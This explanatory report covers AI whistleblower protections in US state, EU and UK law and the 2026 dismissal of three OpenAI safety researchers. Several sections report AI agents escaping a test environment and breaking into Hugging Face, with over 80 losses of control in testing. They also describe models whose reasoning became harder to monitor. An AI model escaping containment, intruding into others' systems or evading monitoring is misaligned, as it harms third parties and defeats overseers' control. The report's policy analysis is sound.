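Illinois's frontier AI law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes whistleblower protections that take effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of a covered employee and its rules for the anonymous channel almost word for word. Both statutes require the same monthly updates and quarterly reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's. One improvement in the Illinois law is that employees can take a warning about danger directly to the state's emergency management agency.

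Illinois's act omits most of the provisions that make California's rules enforceable. It has no contributing-factor test and doesn't provide for legal fees or temporary court orders. It also gives individuals no right to sue, and retaliation isn't among the offences that carry civil penalties. An engineer fired in Illinois would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

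The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 only explains how the act relates to other laws. Legislators should correct this before employees start sending reports that they expect to stay private.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. California and New York have no such requirement. An auditor might find the engineer's omitted test without her help, though perhaps not until months after the model's release. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

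### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

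Bonta brought claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, both under laws older than SB 53. He is seeking court orders and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for every violation. The older laws can cover conduct that SB 53's incident rules don't. Under those rules, a model escaping control without hurting anyone usually isn't a critical safety incident unless the model also deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report many of the 80 cases.

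OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

There is no public evidence that an insider's report prompted the suit. In the introduction to the complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but their warning is a general prediction about advancing AI, not testimony about the July attack. For specific incidents, the introduction mostly cites OpenAI's own admissions and discoveries by Hugging Face and other third parties.

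An insider could still have helped the state privately. For example, Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies could have come from an employee or from company documents. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Pravda.ru is a weak source for a California court filing, and the accusation wouldn't show that any of those employees had contacted the state.

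The case suggests why the state might need insiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, an employee who had read the incident records could tell his office far more than OpenAI did. California law would protect that employee from retaliation if they reasonably believed the records showed a violation.

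## European and British reporting channels

An AI company's employees can also take evidence to a regulator outside the United States. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

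### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The EU AI Office opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent.

Users of the tool must have a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose model or whose AI systems the Office supervises. Commission guidance quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of management or supervisory bodies. AIWI also includes contractors and suppliers. People in any job can use the tool, including sales staff and evaluation engineers.

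Whistleblowers can report possible breaches of the AI Act to the European AI Office. When the channel launched, the Office also welcomed information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone can therefore report a danger without identifying a breach, but the EU's protection against retaliation covers only reports of suspected breaches.

The person submits a report and any documents through an encrypted platform, in any official EU language and without giving a name. According to the European Commission, a secure inbox then lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous. In the engineer's case, the Office would probably want to ask whether the company had repeated the test and what the second score was, which it could not do if she had sent an anonymous letter.

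The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it has the authority to handle the case. It then aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A company could release a model well within that time. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it can't verify how well these protections work in practice.

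### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also has a complaints tool that anyone can use. According to the European Commission, people must give their identity and contact details, and they can't use the tool to complain about the duties of general-purpose model providers. The tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises directly. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that these are mainly systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If the engineer filled in this form by mistake, she would give up her anonymity to make a complaint that the form doesn't cover.

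Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel for complaints about that company, and they must also identify themselves. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) reports that the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for 10 years after closing a file, and that the accused company can gain access to the file to defend itself. A small company that depends on its supplier's model may not want to risk being identified to that supplier.

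None of these channels suits an independent researcher who finds that a developer has neglected a dangerous flaw, unless the researcher has a professional connection to the developer or a product built on its model.

### Reports received and their results

The Commission doesn't appear to have published the number of reports the whistleblower tool has received, or to have announced any investigation or penalty resulting from one. The Office couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence about the quality of the early reports.

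On 29 August the Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that some concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. There is no public evidence that a whistleblower prompted the requests. But an insider's report could help the Office judge whether a company's answers are complete, which would be hard to tell from the answers alone.

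### How the EU Whistleblower Directive works

The tool protects people mainly by concealing who they are. If an employer identifies them, they need the protection of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, which requires every member state to prohibit retaliation. It covers employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of one of the EU laws the directive covers. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

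The directive could also protect outside evaluators, whom the proposed US federal act would often leave out. It covers people who learn of a breach at another organisation through their work, so a researcher at a Paris testing organisation could report a developer whose model they had tested. Where relevant, it also protects the organisation the researcher works for, and it counts cancelling a contract for services early as retaliation. It is less clear whether a developer would be retaliating if it stopped giving an unpaid evaluator access to new models.

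Under the directive, employees can report internally or go directly to an authority, but member states must encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. A report to an EU body counts as an external report, so employees can report to the AI Office.

A person can also go public and keep their protection in any of these situations:

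- They reported to an authority, whether or not they had told the company first, and no appropriate action followed within three months, or six in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

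California's frontier AI law has no equivalent provision. Koivula and Koch caution in a guide to the directive that countries have implemented this part differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

Confidentiality agreements can't block a report or publication that meets the directive's conditions. Someone who makes such a disclosure isn't liable for breaking an agreement or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No employment contract can waive these rights. If the engineer worked in Paris and a dangerous release was imminent, she might therefore be able to publish that the model had crossed the threshold, but she would struggle to show that she also needed to publish its answers about biological weapons. The directive doesn't excuse someone who commits a crime to get the evidence,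 and it doesn't override laws on classified information.

The directive also reverses part of the burden of proof. Suppose again that the company fires the engineer in a reorganisation. Under the American contributing-factor test, she must first prove that her report played some part in the decision. Under the directive, she has to prove only that she made the report and suffered harm, so she wouldn't need the message in which her manager complained about the report. A court must then presume retaliation unless the company proves that it had "duly justified grounds" for firing her.

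European law isn't necessarily more favourable to a whistleblower when her employer argues that it would have fired her anyway. The American test requires the employer to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The directive sets no such standard, so an employer with a plausible record of her poor performance might find a European court easier to satisfy.

### Whether protection began on time

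Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but didn't change Article 87 or the general start date. Protection for AI Act reports therefore began at EU level on 2 August as planned.

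The postponement still affects some whistleblowers, because an employee who reports that a company is ignoring the high-risk requirements may be describing conduct that won't be a breach until those requirements apply. Staff at frontier developers are less affected, because the duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025.

How well whistleblowers are protected also depends on national law. All member states have passed laws to implement the directive, but a 2024 review summarised in the European Commission's *Protection for whistleblowers* found shortcomings in what those laws covered, their protection from retaliation and their exemptions from liability. The exemptions matter most to someone bound by a confidentiality agreement. Before August, Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. There appears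 to be no public list of the countries that have done so. Where a national law doesn't mention the AI Act, an employee may have to persuade a court that Article 87 applies anyway.

### People who reported before August 2026

For just over eight months, the Office accepted reports from people the directive might not protect. The Commission warned them that they had no legal protection if an employer punished them for breaking a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. It added that the directive might already cover some AI-related reports, particularly those about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025).

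AIWI argued that the AI Act is a product safety law, which would mean the directive covered it from the start. But the directive protects reports about laws listed in its annex, and if the AI Act had already counted as one of them, legislators would have had little reason to give it its own clause with a later start date.

It is unclear whether a person who reported in March and lost their job in September would be protected, because they made the report before protection began on 2 August. If the breach was continuing, they would have been wise to report it again after that date.

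### The engineer's case in Europe

The engineer can use the AI Office's tool from California. The AI Act applies to her company if it sells the model in Europe. But leaving a test out of a public safety report may not break the act. She would have a stronger case if the company had failed to address the danger the test revealed, or had left the result out of the documents it gave the Office. She may not know what the company submitted, but the Office could compare those documents with hers.

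European law would not protect her job. AIWI says that a California-based employee doesn't receive the EU's protection against retaliation, and Koivula and Koch explain that this protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. Her citizenship is irrelevant. If she worked in California under an EU employment contract, she would be protected, and so would the salesman.

She could also lose some American protection by reporting only to Brussels. California's frontier AI law doesn't include the AI Office among the recipients for reports of danger. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so her company might sue her for sending the document to a European official. She would be safer taking it to the Attorney General first and asking a lawyer before sending it abroad. AIWI notes that any protection from the Securities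 and Exchange Commission would require a separate procedure.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Workers in Britain can also use the AI Office's tool, but the directive doesn't protect people on British contracts. They rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Those rules protect a worker who makes a "qualifying disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or danger of a listed kind. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these.

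A danger to health or safety can qualify even if nobody has broken a law, and the act sets no minimum number of deaths. The salesman would therefore have a better chance of protection in London than in California if he reported a lawful but dangerous release.

The worker must believe that the danger exists or is "likely". In Kraus v Penna, a case about breaches of legal duties, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. An employer could argue that a 5 per cent chance of a model causing mass deaths falls well short of that standard. The worker could reply that the act refers to people being *endangered*, not harmed, and that a 5 per cent chance of mass deaths already endangers them.

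A worker can always report to their employer. They can also report to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator. Ministers list these bodies and the subjects each one covers in the UK government's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014). The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the body's subjects (UK government explanatory note, 2025) and that the information is substantially true. Reports to most other outsiders, including the press, must meet stricter conditions. For these reports, the worker must not act for personal gain, and making the report must be reasonable in the circumstances. A contract can't prevent a protected disclosure.

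No body on the list appears to cover AI safety as a whole. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2023* (UK government, 2023) lists Ofcom, the communications regulator, for services regulated under the Online Safety Act. That could cover a report about a chatbot showing illegal content on such a service, but probably not one about an unreleased model that helps with biological weapons. The Health and Safety Executive covers some dangers to the public from people's work. An engineer could try to report under that heading, but workplace-safety inspectors may not know what to do with the report.

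The testers at the UK AI Security Institute would understand the evidence far better. But unless the Institute is on the list, a worwho reports to it directly may have to meet the stricter conditions.

British law also protects workers less when an employer had several reasons for a dismissal, because the worker's report must have been the only or main reason. If the engineer's missed deadlines were the main reason, her whistleblowing claim would fail even if her report had contributed to the dismissal.

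### British reform proposals

Several private members' bills, including some from the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer, have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and protect people who report, but none appears to have become law. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the subjects a qualifying disclosure can cover, but this doesn't help someone reporting a dangerous model.

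The government could make a smaller change quickly by adding a body with AI expertise to the list of prescribed persons. It added the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, in 2026. Ministers laid the order before Parliament on 1 May, and it took effect on 2 June, according to the authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). The authority had asked the government to add it, as it explained in *SIA begins process of gaining PIDA prescribed person status* (2026). Adding the AI Security Institute would make it easier for workers to report there, but wouldn't give the institute power to stop a release.

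Prescribed bodies generally have to publish annual reports on the disclosures they receive. CQC's *Prescribed persons reports* (2025) describes this duty for England's health and care regulator. No similar figures on AI safety disclosures appear to exist in Britain.

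## Dismissals of AI researchers and how retaliation is proved

No court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier developer retaliated against a safety researcher. The dispute closest to testing the law began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers say they acted within the scope of their jobs and that the company's reasons were a pretext.

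### The three researchers

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the three started a paper with staff from several companies about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The paper argued that this reasoning gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the work they did next. Korbak studied why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for behaviour that goes against their developers' intentions. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. A petition in favour of pacing was signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

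Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI let METR, the outside evaluator, conduct its own inquiry, Korbak became METR's technical contact.

### From the leak to the dismissals

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

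By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt about it, and gave him a version without company secrets. METR had meanwhile taken on Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records of the attack. Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

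On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

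OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. No public information connects the three researchers with that case.

A week after the phone searches, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. It gave each a different explanation:

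- Korbak heard that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He says the company's complaint was about how he communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said or when.
- Balesni heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.
- Wang heard that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the access dated from recruiting work and that she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. In her account she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

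The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that weak and differing reasons given in simultaneous meetings look like pretexts. The simultaneous meetings are poor evidence of pretext, since companies often dismiss several people at once so that they can't warn each other. The differing reasons also prove little, because one investigation can find different faults in different people.

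### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused three unnamed people of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied being the source of the leak, which they said had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak had tried to follow policies on outside contacts that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation, they said. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which nobody had ever raised with them. The letter didn't ask for their jobs back. It made three requests:

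1. OpenAI should keep the promise that Sam Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. It should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how staff may work with them.

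OpenAI had seen the requests before they became public. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, describes a 7 October memo in which a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the requests. The Indian Express (2026) printed OpenAI's public reply of 9 October in full. OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't describe the breach. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

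In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He was less sure later that month. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him wished the cause were only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". By then OpenAI was referring to a "pattern of misconduct", but it still had not given details.

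| Subject | Agreed | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Korbak used it to contact Greenblatt, and OpenAI had not approved it | Whether deleting messages was normal caution or a breach of trust | What the messages contained |
| Confidential information | OpenAI was investigating a leak about model designs | Whether any of the three gave secrets to anyone outside | What OpenAI believes they shared, and with whom |
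| The executive's email | Wang had access, and OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem | Whether she opened sensitive mail once by mistake or did something worse | What OpenAI objected to |
| The reason for the dismissals | They followed an internal investigation | Whether safety work or criticism played any part | The investigation's findings and the further "breach of trust" |

### What followed, October to December

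Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, commented on the day of the first report, before the researchers had told their side. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* takes its title from his comment. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

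The letter also repeats a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. There is no public evidence that either employee was one of the three. If one was, that person would have a much stronger retaliation claim, because the warning was specific and turned out to be right.

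OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the lawmakers publicly, and it had no legal duty to. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, point out that Democrats gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigation file.

No state inquiry into the dismissals or lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public. California's November suit against OpenAI is not a retaliation case. The lack of a lawsuit after two months is weak evidence about the merits, since employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. The researchers may also be negotiating, or their contracts may require private arbitration.

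The clearest policy change came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers the assessors' access far below an employee's, partly because OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. All three researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI does not appear to have published general rules on how its staff may deal with outside safety organisations. Such rules were the letter's most practical request and would have been a small burden on the company.

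Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and the colleagues are anonymous. Several former employees criticised the company by name, including Girish Sastry, who accused it of giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade. Current staff said almost nothing in public. Their silence is consistent with fear, but people also tend to keep quiet when they don't know the facts of a colleague's dismissal.

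### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had earlier fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's April 2024 article *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was not clear at the time what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner was a safety researcher on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

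He gave his own account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason he wasn't just getting another warning. The document he allegedly leaked was about preparing for advanced AI. He had checked it for sensitive material and then sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he said was normal practice.

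OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Both sides therefore agree that he took security concerns to the board, but disagree about whether this contributed to his dismissal.

A third possibility is that OpenAI's leaders distrusted Aschenbrenner over the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return as chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that he appeared not to have signed it, while 95 per cent of staff did. If so, the leaders may have treated him unfairly, but not in retaliation for a safety warning.

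The main difference from 2026 is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which document it objected to, while Korbak and Balesni say it never told them. If his account of the dismissal meeting is accurate, OpenAI came close to admitting that his memo contributed to his firing. That probably wouldn't have won him a case, because the memo described weak security rather than a breach of the law, and California had not yet passed SB 53. Someone in his position today could argue under SB 53 that a thief might use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe.

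### Whether the three made a protected report

If all three researchers worked in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, they would first have to prove under the contributing-factor test that they made a protected report and that it played some part in their dismissal.

Korbak and Balesni are probably covered employees under SB 53, because their jobs were to assess or reduce serious risks from AI models. Korbak's best candidate for a protected report is his repeated warning, over months, that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni's is the proposal he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Each would need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The July attack helps their case, since the agents had escaped control and OpenAI's researchers used the models' written reasoning to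 work out what had happened. But Balesni's proposal that the whole industry should avoid certain designs may be too general, especially if OpenAI hadn't adopted those designs.

Section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking. The three have not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking a law. However, any of them may have told managers that the company's monitoring fell short of its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If Korbak did, OpenAI couldn't reply that he was only doing his job, because section 1102.5 protects reports that are part of an employee's duties. It also protects people whose employer believes they have gone to the authorities or may do so.

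On the public evidence so far, Wang has the weakest claim. She signed a petition to the US government and warned on social media about the speed of AI development, but these were general opinions about the industry, not information about a particular danger at OpenAI. Through her work on safety cases, she may have made internal reports that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Whether talking to METR was protected

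Probably no current American law protects someone for giving information to an outside evaluator their company has brought in. SB 53, section 1102.5, Dodd-Frank and the law covering federal contractors' staff each protect reports only to certain recipients, and outside evaluators aren't among them.

The best counter-argument rests on Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. A contracted evaluator arguably fits that description. But METR was investigating how AI agents behaved, not fraud against shareholders, and the law mainly applies to publicly traded companies. Senator Grassley's federal bill uses similar wording for AI dangers and might have covered reports to METR, but Congress hasn't passed it.

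OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to METR, so he didn't need a whistleblower law to do it, and he would be in trouble only if he went beyond what the company allowed. His contact with METR could still matter in court if OpenAI used it as an excuse to remove someone whose internal warnings it disliked. The law could protect those warnings even though it didn't protect the messages to METR.

### Evidence that would help each side

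OpenAI fired the researchers within two months of Balesni's August proposal and about five weeks after METR published its report. California's Labor Code presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected conduct, which appears to include reports under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption, and the leak of 1 September gives OpenAI an obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI had also tolerated the researchers' criticism for some time. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

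Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that OpenAI fired the three two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed the company to working with an outside evaluator. The timing was embarrassing, but it hardly shows a motive, since a company planning to silence its contacts with evaluators would have had good reason to choose a different week.

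**Treatment of colleagues.** Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing and kept their jobs, so signing it can't have been enough to get someone fired. It would be more useful to know what happened to others who messaged outsiders on Signal. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If the leak inquiry had found disappearing messages turned on in the phone of an engineer who had never complained about safety, and OpenAI had only warned the engineer, that would be strong evidence for the researchers. If OpenAI had fired the engineer, that would help the company just as much.

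The investigators' report is probably the most important document in the dispute. OpenAI's case is strong if the report predates the dismissals and identifies what information each person mishandled and which rule they broke, but weak if it contains little beyond "disappearing messages". Judges are also suspicious of employers whose reasons change. Critics say that OpenAI's have, but its later statements, though vague, are mostly consistent with what it said at the time. Its first statement mentioned both accessing and handling information, and the company also said then that the misconduct went beyond sharing with an outside group.

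Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. An email confirming this would help him a great deal, unless it set limits on topics or channels that he then ignored. The researchers' point about unfinished policies helps Korbak only in part, because OpenAI's general confidentiality rules applied throughout. Wang's dispute may be the easiest to settle, because email logs should show how many of the executive's messages she opened, and the IT department should have a record of her request to remove the access.

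If the researchers proved that a protected report contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. An honest belief that they had leaked could be enough, even without proof that any of them had, if the same belief would have led OpenAI to fire an employee who had never raised a concern. The deleted messages may hurt OpenAI's case because it can't show what they contained. But a judge may think it reasonable for a company to distrust staff who delete their messages to the suspected recipient of a leak.

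### Why an unexplained dismissal frightens colleagues

Even if OpenAI was right and each of the three had done something that any company would punish, their colleagues still wouldn't know what it was. They know that the three criticised the company, worked with METR and used Signal, and that they all lost their jobs on the same day. A cautious employee will do less of each of these things. OpenAI is entitled to deter leaks, but because it won't say exactly what conduct it punishes, it also deters conversations that it says it wants.

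This could damage the outside assessments that OpenAI has just agreed to. Assessors depend on staff to tell them which records exist and which results look odd. Wang said she feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Assessors would have trouble detecting that fear, because an employee who is afraid to report a problem gives much the same answers as one who has no problem to report. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. But much of what people know about the scale of that attack comes from METR's report, and Korbak was the employee who helped METR understand the records.

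OpenAI's assurances can do little to fix this because, as thezvi observes, the company would say it supported open discussion whether or not it did. Staff will learn more from what happens to the next person who criticises a release or disagrees with a manager in front of an assessor.

### Why OpenAI may be unable to explain itself

OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and it may have good reasons. If it publicly accused a named person of leaking and couldn't prove it, that person could sue for defamation. Its statements could also become evidence in a retaliation case, so its lawyers have probably advised it to say as little as possible. If the leak involved a secret model design, describing it in detail could confirm the design to competitors.

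These reasons are more convincing for not telling the public than for not telling the researchers, who already know what was on their phones. Employers in California generally don't have to give a reason for dismissing someone, and a written reason would give the researchers' lawyers something to challenge. But Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and it could do that without revealing anything to a competitor.

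OpenAI could also show the file to the independent directors on its Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter. The committee could check whether the investigators found a real breach and whether OpenAI had treated other staff the same way, then tell employees what it found without publishing the evidence. There is no public sign that this has happened.

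## Outside evaluators and researchers: access, legal risk and the right to publish

A developer can't fire outside evaluators, but it can limit what they see, edit what they write, or not invite them back. It has more power over researchers who test its models without an agreement, because it can close their accounts and may be able to sue them.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluation is more independent if the developer doesn't pay for it, doesn't choose the evidence and can't veto the published text. Few evaluations of frontier models meet all three conditions.

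The non-profit METR doesn't take payment from developers for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer to invite it to do future assessments.

Outside evaluators need access as well as money. Someone testing the public version of a model often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). Evaluators may also need to hide their questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass the same test. Anthropic told outside testers that its settings prevented it from storing their work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator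 Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2025) had accepted a similar condition the previous October, when it reviewed OpenAI's work on whether attackers could retrain an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous uses. METR disclosed the condition at the top of both posts, so readers know that OpenAI could have blocked criticism, but they can't tell whether it did.

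Developers need to check drafts for trade secrets and security flaws, which justifies a right to remove particular facts. A right to approve the whole text goes further, because it lets the developer bargain over the conclusions.

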